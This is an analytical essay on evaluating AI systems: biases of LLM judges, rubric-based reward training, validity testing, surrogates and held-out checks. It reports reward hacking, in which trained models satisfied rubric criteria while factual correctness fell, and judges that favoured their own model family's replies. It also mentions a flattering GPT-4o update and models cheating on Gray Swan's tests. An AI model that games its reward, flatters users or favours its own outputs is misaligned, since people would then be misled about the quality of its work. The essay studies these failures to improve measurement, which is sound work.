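Developers who want to replace human raters with AI judges need to know whether the two make the same kinds of error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models from four companies on 2,377 student essays, using the methods that educational researchers apply to human examiners. Of the essays, 977 were practice answers for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The rest were in English.

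On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points. Every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay, so a developer who compares judges only by correlation would miss the difference in severity. The human scores came from practice websites that did not record who gave them, so it is uncertain how harsh each judge really was, but the gap between judges doesn't depend on those scores. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the AI judges spanned 15 to 33 per cent.

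Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harsher judges failed 56 per cent of all the essays when the human scores would have passed them. Correcting the judge's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced that to 10 per cent, but another 16 per cent then passed when they should have failed. Upgrading a judge can also make it look as if the students have changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

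A uniformly harsh judge does less harm in reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question, because it lowers each score and the group's average by the same amount. But a developer who changes judges halfway through training can't compare rewards from before and after the change.

Asking the same judge again is a cheap way to get a steadier score. Nine of the 12 judges were already consistent enough after one attempt, and the others needed two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from a trained rater's scores than a second trained rater was. The variances that Sunkavalli reports for the Brazilian essays show how little repetition helps. They are 4,048 for severity, 245 for the judge's reaction to the essay topic, 3,471 for its reaction to the particular essay and 1,877 for variation between attempts. One score therefore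 typically strays from the average of many such judges by

√(4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877) ≈ 98 points

Repetition reduces only the last term, so even unlimited attempts by the same judge would not lower this below about 88. One score from each of 12 judges would lower it to about 28. But the 12 judges scored on average nearly 90 points more harshly than the humans did, and adding more judges like them would not correct that.

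The evidence on halo is less clear. Sunkavalli's planned comparison, which used different exams for the judges and the human raters, suggested that the judges showed more halo. When he compared them on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. There is therefore no credible evidence of excess halo in the judges, but he hasn't ruled it out. Scoring each quality in a separate request roughly halved the halo among the cheaper judges. A supervisor can't separate his ratings this way, because he remembers the score he gave for punctuality when he scores teamwork.

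### Favouring a model's own family

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models write replies in simulated mental health and coaching conversations, then had each model grade all 3,000 replies on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its own replies an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them an average of 3.16. Keeman and Keeman call the gap of 0.99 a self-preference premium.

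Part of the gap is leniency toward all the replies, however. Across the full set, Gemini's average was about 0.70 above the other judges'. Since each model wrote a third of the replies, Gemini must have scored the other models' replies about 0.56 higher, which leaves roughly 0.4 specific to its own family. The GPT and Claude judges scored their own families' replies slightly lower than the other judges did, so self-preference isn't universal. Keeman and Keeman have released their own judge, which gives them an interest in finding fault with the alternatives.

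### More than one defensible rating

Developers usually choose a judge by comparing its ratings with people's, which assumes that each item has one correct rating. Suppose the support company asks whether 100 replies are sympathetic. The answer is clear for 60 of them, but either "yes" or "no" would be reasonable for the other 40, and the human raters always choose "no" when they are unsure. The first judge also answers "no" on those 40 but gets 10 of the clear cases wrong. The second gets all the clear cases right but answers "yes" on the other 40. The company picks the first judge because it agrees with people on 90 replies and the second agrees on only 60, even though all of the second judge's answers were reasonable.

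In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34 per cent worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. One remedy is to let raters tick every answer they consider reasonable. Another is to add a "maybe" option and explain when to use it.

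### Training against a rubric

A rubric that improves a judge's scores may still be a poor reward, because training changes the answers being judged. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained small models on medical and science questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the judges' verdicts.

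With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. The weak judge credited the model with meeting medical criteria it had not met before, but the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. In these cases, the judge had often accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, or credited a point that the answer only implied. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

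A stronger judge did not fix the second problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

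The decline probably happened for the same reason that Reply B won. These rubrics put 90.2 per cent of their weight on including something and only 8.6 per cent on avoiding errors or other faults. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1 and 22.5 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with different rubric weights, so they haven't proved that the imbalance caused the decline. Their panel also consisted of AI models, which may have biases of their own.

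The way a judge combines criteria also affects answer length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that training a medical model on separate scores for each criterion led to answers about twice as long as training it on one overall score from the same rubric. It suggests that a judge giving an overall score stops rewarding additions once they no longer change its view of the answer, whereas a sum rewards every extra point. Psychologists had tried to stop raters from relying on an overall impression, but here doing so helped limit padding.

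More detailed rubrics clearly improve AI judges' scoring, which more detailed anchored scales did not clearly do for supervisors. But a model trained on those scores can learn to meet the rubric's criteria at the expense of the answer's quality.

### Asking experts afterwards

People judging whether a rubric has made a model more useful should not have to use that rubric. The most favourable result comes from *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that trained a Gemini model to interview simulated patients. An AI judge scored diagnosis, treatment plans, communication and other qualities on 26 scales, for up to 3 points in total. The model then lost 2 points of reward if it invented clinical information and 3 if it proposed something dangerous for that patient. It also lost up to 1 point for very long interviews, because without this penalty it asked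 about every possible symptom.

Board-certified clinicians compared the models' work on 97 cases without knowing which model was which, and preferred the trained model's work in 87.6 per cent of them. The heavy penalties may explain why this turned out better than Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, but the models and judges also differed. The trained model still missed warning signs in 31.5 per cent of deliberately difficult cases, down from 45.5 per cent. We can't tell from the clinicians' preferences whether patients would recover sooner, and Liévin and colleagues say that tests in real medical practice are still necessary.

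Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a model extract research goals and rubrics from published papers, then used the rubrics to train another model to write research plans. The plans grew so long in early tests that the researchers had to impose a strict length limit. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70 per cent of the goals.

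Even when experts don't know the source of each answer, their evaluation is not independent if they score with the rubric used in development. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) acknowledges this problem. The developers used a 21-item rubric to improve the system, and human raters used the same rubric to compare it with human audiologists.

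Experts may also disagree about what they want. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to advise hospital doctors, using rubrics that another model wrote after seeing what later happened to each patient. The small model scored 84.9 per cent on such rubrics, and GPT-5 scored 77.8 per cent. In blind comparisons with GPT-5 on spine patients, two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the small model's answers 85.6 per cent of the time. Two family doctors, comparing the two models' answers about patients with obesity, preferred the small model's only 48.0 per cent of the time. When GPT-5 was the judge, it chose its own answer every time.

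The small model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons wanted exhaustive lists because they considered it negligent to miss a possibility. The family doctors wanted the conclusion first and objected to ordering every test when resources were short. A single set of weights is unlikely to suit both groups. Nagar and colleagues suggest letting clinicians control how the model responds.

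## Choosing and checking a target without the true one

The surgeons and family doctors wanted different things from a medical assistant, and no perfect measure existed to settle who was right. Most employers and developers also have only several flawed measures. They must choose one to pay or train toward and find a way to notice when it misleads them. Gottfredson suggests comparing the measures on validity, reliability, susceptibility to compromise, cost and acceptability.

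### Five grounds for comparison

Validity comes first, because a measure of the wrong thing isn't useful even if it is inexpensive and popular. Gottfredson divides validity into construct validity, which is what a measure captures, and relevance, which is how much that quality matters to the organisation. A typing test may measure typing speed almost perfectly and still be irrelevant to the support company if fast typists solve no more problems than slow ones. Judging relevance requires a clear goal and some theory of how one person's work affects everyone else's. For example, a careless agent may cost the company more through the supervision he needs than through his mistakes.

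Reliability matters most when a score decides an individual's pay. How easily a measure can be compromised depends partly on who administers it, since raters may grow careless or lenient over time and examiners may stop enforcing time limits. Hands-on tests are also harder to keep secure than written ones. Hundreds of soldiers can take a written test at once, but hands-on testing can take weeks, so those who have finished can describe the tasks to those still waiting.

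People also respond differently once a measure has consequences for them. Gottfredson cites research from 1983 which found that when an organisation used the same performance measure first for research and then for appraisal, the two sets of scores were sometimes uncorrelated.

Hands-on tests are expensive because they tie up equipment, examiners and working time. Ratings cost little unless supervisors have to keep notes all year. A measure is acceptable if workers, unions and regulators will put up with it. People tend to trust a test that looks like the job, and they distrust one on which some groups score lower, even if it is as valid as the alternatives.

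An AI developer may need different measures for training and for checking. Reinforcement learning can use millions of scores, so each score has to take little time and effort to produce, and the reward has to stay valid as training pushes it upward. A check may need only a few hundred scores, so an expert can spend an hour on each.

### One score or several

When no single measure covers a job, an employer can combine several into one *composite* score, as a college does when it averages a student's grades. Psychologists argued for decades about whether this makes sense. Herbert Toops insisted in 1944 that researchers need one general success score for each worker. Raymond Cattell objected to adding unlike measures, since ten men and two bottles of beer don't make the same total as two men and ten bottles.

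A composite score requires someone to decide how much weight to give each part, and keeping the scores separate only postpones that decision. An employer who scores applicants separately on speed, accuracy and tact, but has only one vacancy, still has to weigh the three scores, and may do so in his head and differently for each applicant.

Dailey (1990), in *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development*, reports that Schmidt and Kaplan proposed in 1971 to choose between a composite and separate measures according to purpose. For a practical decision, they recommended a composite that weights each part by its economic value to the organisation, even if the parts are unrelated. For understanding why people perform well, they recommended separate measures, because a total doesn't show which parts a test predicts. Since researchers usually have both purposes, Schmidt and Kaplan advised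 using both a composite and separate measures.

Dailey's own study, a master's thesis, illustrates how much the weights can matter. He gave 157 bank tellers a written test of making change and collected five measures of their accuracy over three months. These were customer complaints, supervisors' ratings, the amounts by which their cash was over and short, and the number of such errors. He then combined the five in different ways and correlated each composite with the test. The signs below are reversed so that a positive figure means better test scores went with better work:

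| Weighting scheme | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|
| Most weight to the measures that agreed least with the others | 0.22 |
| Equal weights | 0.16 |
| Weights chosen by six experienced supervisors | 0.13 |
| Most weight to the measures that agreed most with the others | 0.03 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant. The scheme in the last row relied heavily on cash over and cash short, which correlated 0.94 with each other and hardly at all with the test. The scheme in the first row relied on complaints and supervisors' ratings, which the six experts considered least relevant. A bank that tried all four schemes and kept the best result would have justified the test mainly by its relation to these least relevant measures. A bank should therefore choose the weights before it sees the correlations.

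Using the experts' weights instead of equal weights made little difference, since the two composites shared 94 per cent of their variation. Weights generally matter less when the parts rise and fall together, because the same people then rank highest under most schemes.

### The weights in a rifleman's score

The US Marines' hands-on test for riflemen, part of the military's project in the 1980s, turned 15 task scores into one total:

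total = 0.60 × core tasks + 0.25 × live fire + 0.15 × supplementary tasks

The core tasks were 12 basic duties such as land navigation and first aid, and the supplementary tasks were harder versions of two of them. Experts set the weights by judging how important each task was to the job.

Suppose a rifleman named Cole scores 80 on the core tasks, 50 on live fire and 60 on the supplementary tasks, and another named Reed scores 65, 85 and 60. Cole's weighted total is slightly higher, at 69.5 to Reed's 69.25. If the experts had moved 0.05 of the weight from the core tasks to live fire, Reed would have won by 70.25 to 68.

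The weights also affect which recruits look promising. The National Research Council reports that land navigation correlated 0.51 with the aptitude score the Marines used to assign recruits to the infantry, while live fire correlated only 0.13. Random error explains little of the gap, since correcting for each task's reliability gives about 0.60 and 0.19. Imagine a total made up of only these two tasks, on the same scale, with a weight of w on navigation and 1 − w on live fire. If the two tasks correlate 0.20 with each other (an invented figure), then

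correlation of total with aptitude = (0.51w + 0.13(1 − w)) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 0.4w(1 − w))

The correlation is 0.50 when w is 0.8 and 0.24 when w is 0.2. The aptitude score looks about twice as useful under the first set of weights, even though the recruits and their shooting are the same. A service that valued navigation would conclude that it needed high-aptitude recruits, while one that valued shooting might relax its standards.

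The Council argues that a service should judge whether a total reflects its mission before using that total as a benchmark for other measures. It doesn't suggest that the Marines chose the wrong weights. Gottfredson adds that wrong weights unfairly penalise people who are weak in whatever the score overweights or strong in whatever it underweights.

### Adding rewards or setting limits

AI developers face the same choice when they want several things from a model. They can add the rewards for those things together, as OpenAI did with the signals behind the flattering GPT-4o update, or keep some of them separate as limits.

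Suppose the support company compares two versions of its chatbot. The cautious one solves 70 per cent of problems and makes a false promise in 1 per cent of conversations. The bold one solves 95 per cent and makes false promises in 7 per cent. If the company subtracts 4 points for each percentage point of false promises, the bold version wins by 67 to 66. If it subtracts 5, the cautious version wins by 65 to 60. When both measures are combined into a single sum like this, enough solved problems can always make up for more false promises, and a small change in the penalty can reverse the choice.

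The company could instead aim to solve as many problems as possible while keeping false promises to at most 2 per cent of conversations. The cautious version then wins however many problems the bold one solves. A common way to train toward such a limit is to raise the penalty automatically while the model exceeds the limit and lower the penalty once the model complies. Dailey mentions a similar method that employers have long used, called multiple cutoffs. Applicants must reach a minimum on every measure, however well they do on the others.

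Someone still has to choose the 2 per cent limit, and a model that meets it has no reason to go down to 1 per cent. If the software that detects false promises overlooks the vaguely worded ones, training will favour vague promises under either arrangement. Limits therefore suit harms that no gain would justify, provided the developer can detect them fairly well.

A less obvious problem with sums is that a reward's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. If nearly every reply scores 9 or 10 for accuracy while friendliness scores run from 1 to 10, friendliness will decide most comparisons even with equal weights. Dailey avoided this by putting all five of his measures on a standard scale before combining them.

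### Agreement between different methods

Combining measures doesn't show whether any of them measures what it is supposed to. Inn, Hulin and Tucker recommend using several measures whose errors are unrelated, so that any agreement is unlikely to come from a shared mistake. Gottfredson warns that measures can correlate highly because they are contaminated in the same way. For instance, if crowdworkers and an AI judge both favour long answers, their ratings will agree partly because of length.

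Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this concern into a procedure. They treated every score as the product of a quality and a method of measuring it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods. The support company might measure its agents' accuracy and tact, each by a supervisor's rating and by an expert's review of transcripts. Campbell and Fiske would then look for four things:

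1. The two measures of accuracy correlate well with each other.
2. They correlate better than accuracy by one method does with tact by the other.
3. They also correlate better than accuracy and tact do when both come from the same method.
4. With more than two qualities, the pattern of correlations among them is similar whichever method the company uses.

The first is evidence of *convergent validity*, meaning that different methods agree about the same quality. The others are evidence of *discriminant validity*, meaning that a measure can tell its own quality from others. The third is often the hardest to achieve. Campbell and Fiske illustrate this with a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which classmates rated one another's character and the children also took a word-association test:

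| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Courtesy and honesty, both from classmates' ratings | 0.74 |
| Courtesy from ratings and courtesy from the word test | 0.13 |
| Honesty from ratings and honesty from the word test | 0.12 |
| Honesty from ratings and courtesy from the word test | 0.14 |

Children whose classmates rated them as courteous tended to be rated as honest too, but scores on the word test barely correlated with the ratings of either trait. This is partly because the word test was unreliable. Correcting for its random error would raise the correlation for courtesy from 0.13 to about 0.27, still far below the 0.74 between the two ratings. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children really are more honest.

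A measure can also fail because it correlates too closely with a measure of something else. In 1936 Robert Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with one of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social test correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.40 with different kinds of questions in the alertness test, so there was little sign that the social test measured a separate ability.

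AI benchmarks have a similar problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that larger models tend to do better on almost everything. When researchers use standard statistical methods to extract capabilities from many benchmark scores, the main one is therefore often a stand-in for model size. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks may agree even if neither benchmark measures anything specific to mathematics. The thesis proposes a statistical model that accounts for size separately. Its capability estimates predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than those from an existing method based on scaling laws.

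Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye, and later researchers used more elaborate statistics. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a proposal to modernise the method, says that these later methods often fail to produce a solution and that experts disagree about how to set them up. The proposal keeps the original comparisons but applies them to correlations from a statistical model that has first been tested against the data.

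Researchers can also check a measure by changing the thing it is supposed to capture. Gottfredson mentions giving workers training that ought to raise their scores if the interpretation of those scores is right. A developer could insert factual errors into good answers and have an AI judge score them again. The judge's accuracy scores should fall while its tact scores stay about the same.

### Testing for an unintended outcome

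The same idea applies to a finished predictive model. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than an outcome it should not predict. Since the true target is usually unobservable, the test uses one or more acceptable stand-ins for it.

The test converts the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome, using data from a separate group of people. It then measures how far the probabilities are from the actual outcomes for everyone else. Suppose a student's score converts to a 70 per cent chance of above-average grades, and she gets them. The squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If the same score converts to a 50 per cent chance that she is a woman, the squared error for gender is 0.25. The model passes if, across many students, the errors for the unintended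 outcome are larger than those for the intended one by more than chance would explain.

Coston tried this on law school data, with first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam as acceptable outcomes. The models passed for gender but not for race. One model failed for race even though it had been trained to hide race and its scores correlated only 0.10 with race, less than with any of the acceptable outcomes.

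The result for race is hard to interpret, however, because 93 per cent of the students in the data were white. A model that could not tell students apart would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white, with an average squared error of about 0.07. For above-median grades, it would give everyone a 50 per cent chance, with an error of 0.25. Its error would therefore be lower for race than for grades, and converting the scores does not remove this difference. The ordinary model's scores correlated 0.39 with race, more than with any acceptable outcome, which is a separate reason for concern.

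Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small. Passing is more informative, but only about the unintended outcome that somebody thought to test. For example, a hospital could have tested whether its software predicted spending better than illness, but only if it already suspected that the two differed.

Coston also warns against altering a model until it passes. If researchers plan four tests and accept a 5 per cent overall risk of a false pass, the method she uses requires the strongest result to have less than a 1.25 per cent probability of arising by chance. She advises listing every candidate model before testing, including any meant as remedies if the first one fails.

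### Outcomes that arrive too late

Sometimes the true target can be measured, but only after too long a wait. The support company may want to know whether customers are still with it after a year, but it can't wait a year to judge each version of its chatbot. It can use a *surrogate*, an earlier outcome that stands in for the later one. The idea comes from medicine, and social scientists have extended it by combining several weak surrogates into an index that predicts the later outcome.

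A strong correlation isn't enough to make a surrogate safe. Suppose that in the company's records, each extra point of customer satisfaction goes with two more customers in every 100 staying for the year. A new chatbot raises satisfaction by three points, so the company expects to keep six more. But the chatbot raised satisfaction by promising free repairs, and ten customers in every 100 leave when they receive the bill, for a net loss of four. The correlation didn't predict this loss because the chatbot affected loyalty in a way that satisfaction didn't capture.

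*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to check such stand-ins. The software first checks whether the cases with measurements of both the stand-in and the real outcome resemble the whole population. It then compares the two in individual cases, in overall estimates, and across experiments, places or periods. A stand-in can be too noisy to judge one user and still give the right average for a million. It can also look accurate case by case but have small errors that all tilt the result toward one side of an experiment.

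The National Research Council judges cheaper tests for soldiers by the decisions they lead to. A written test could replace a hands-on one if the services would choose the same entrance tests and selection rules whichever one they used.

Darmon and colleagues describe six uses at Meta. Four ended with an accepted stand-in, sometimes after correction, and now support about 7,500 experiments a year. In the other two, the checks rejected every candidate, which stopped Meta from using a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes. These rejections are encouraging because they show that the checks don't simply accept every candidate.

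### Correcting a cheap measure with a costly one

A company that can't afford expert judgment of every reply can still afford it for a sample. Suppose an AI judge passes 90 per cent of a chatbot's 100,000 replies. Experts review 400 of them, chosen at random. They fail 50 that the judge passed and pass 2 that it failed, so the judge is too generous by 48 in 400, or 12 percentage points. The company can then correct the judge's average:

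estimated quality = average cheap score for all replies + average of (costly score − cheap score) in the sample

This gives 90 − 12 = 78 per cent. The corrected estimate has a typical error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the 400 expert verdicts alone. Without the judge, the company would need about 590 expert reviews to be as precise. A recent version of this method, which handles more complicated estimates, is called *prediction-powered inference*.

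The correction helps only if the proxy measure contains useful information. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the experts', the typical error would rise to about 2.6 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. Darmon and colleagues prove that correcting a proxy measure that is already good enough can also do harm, because the small sample adds random error.

The sample must also represent all the replies. If the experts review only conversations that led to complaints, their sample will contain too many bad replies, and the correction will make the chatbot look worse than it is. If the company reviews every complaint and a random 1 per cent of other conversations, it can fix this by counting each conversation in that 1 per cent 100 times. But if it doesn't know why some conversations reached the experts and others didn't, the weights depend on guesses, and weighting can't repair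 a sample that differs severely from the full set of replies. Meta ran into this problem when it compared software for detecting scams with human reviewers' labels. Darmon and colleagues recommend collecting new labels where they are missing or limiting the conclusion to the cases the sample represents.

Even a good correction applies only to the system and period it came from. If the company trains its chatbot against the AI judge, the chatbot may learn to write the kind of bad reply that the judge passes, and then a correction of 12 points will be too small. The company therefore needs a fresh sample after training. The correction also improves the estimate of average quality without improving the score of any particular reply, so a reward made of those scores is as faulty as before.

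### Judging whole pieces of work

Expert judgment is more useful when it covers a complete piece of work. Gottfredson says that a test made of separate tasks can miss the parts of a job that fall in the "seams" between them, such as setting priorities, returning to interrupted tasks and dealing with other people's mistakes. Test designers also tend to leave out rare tasks, even though these may require the most judgment.

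Mazeika and colleagues (2025) avoid some of these gaps in the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. Partial success earns no credit, so an agent can't get a high score by completing only the easy parts of projects.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 per cent. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated at the same rate in Gray Swan's tests, so a developer would need both measures to see that the two models differ on the index but not in how often they cheated.

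Judging a finished project takes far longer than running a unit test, so the index is a poor source of rewards, though it is a useful check. It covers only part of what an employer may want. A freelance project normally ends when the client receives the work, so the index can't measure how easily someone else could maintain the result a year later.

### Keeping a measure out of training

A *held-out measure* is a measure that is not used in training. Its main use is to show when a rising score no longer means better work, as the gold score did for Gao and colleagues and the hidden test did on BaitBench.

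The held-out measure should use a different method from the reward, for the reason Campbell and Fiske gave. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update did not meet this condition, because both the test and the reward relied on users' approval. A review by people who knew the right answers would have been more likely to expose the fault.

A developer can combine such a check with weaker optimisation, by stopping training early, limiting how far the model may drift or choosing among fewer versions. The aim is to stop near the peak of true quality, which is hard to locate with a small sample. If experts approve 78 per cent of replies in a fresh sample of 400 at each stage, the measured difference between two stages will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance. Using the same 400 customer questions each time reduces this noise, because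 no stage gets a harder set of questions than another.

A check used repeatedly can become a target. Suppose the company trains 20 equally good versions of its chatbot and releases the one with the highest expert score. By luck alone, that score will typically be about 4 points too high. Scoring the chosen version on a new sample would remove this error, but it would not correct for a weakness in the experts. If they liked confident replies, for example, choosing the top scorer would favour overconfident versions every time.

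Choosing between versions of a model by a held-out measure puts much less pressure on that measure than using it as a reward. A company choosing among 20 versions has 20 chances to be misled by the measure, while reinforcement learning may act on millions of scores. The risk grows when developers study each failure, retrain the model to remove it and test again, or when a score becomes well known. Anthropic included its Remote Labor Index result in the announcement of its new models, so other developers now have a reason to aim for a higher one.

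Developers can keep a held-out measure useful for longer by checking it less often, keeping its questions private and saving one set for a single test before release. For written tests, Gottfredson recommends frequent revisions and alternative forms so that people can't learn the questions in advance. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a higher score on the new form doesn't prove that the model has improved. Developers can compare the difficulty of the two forms by giving both to several of the same models before retiring the old one.
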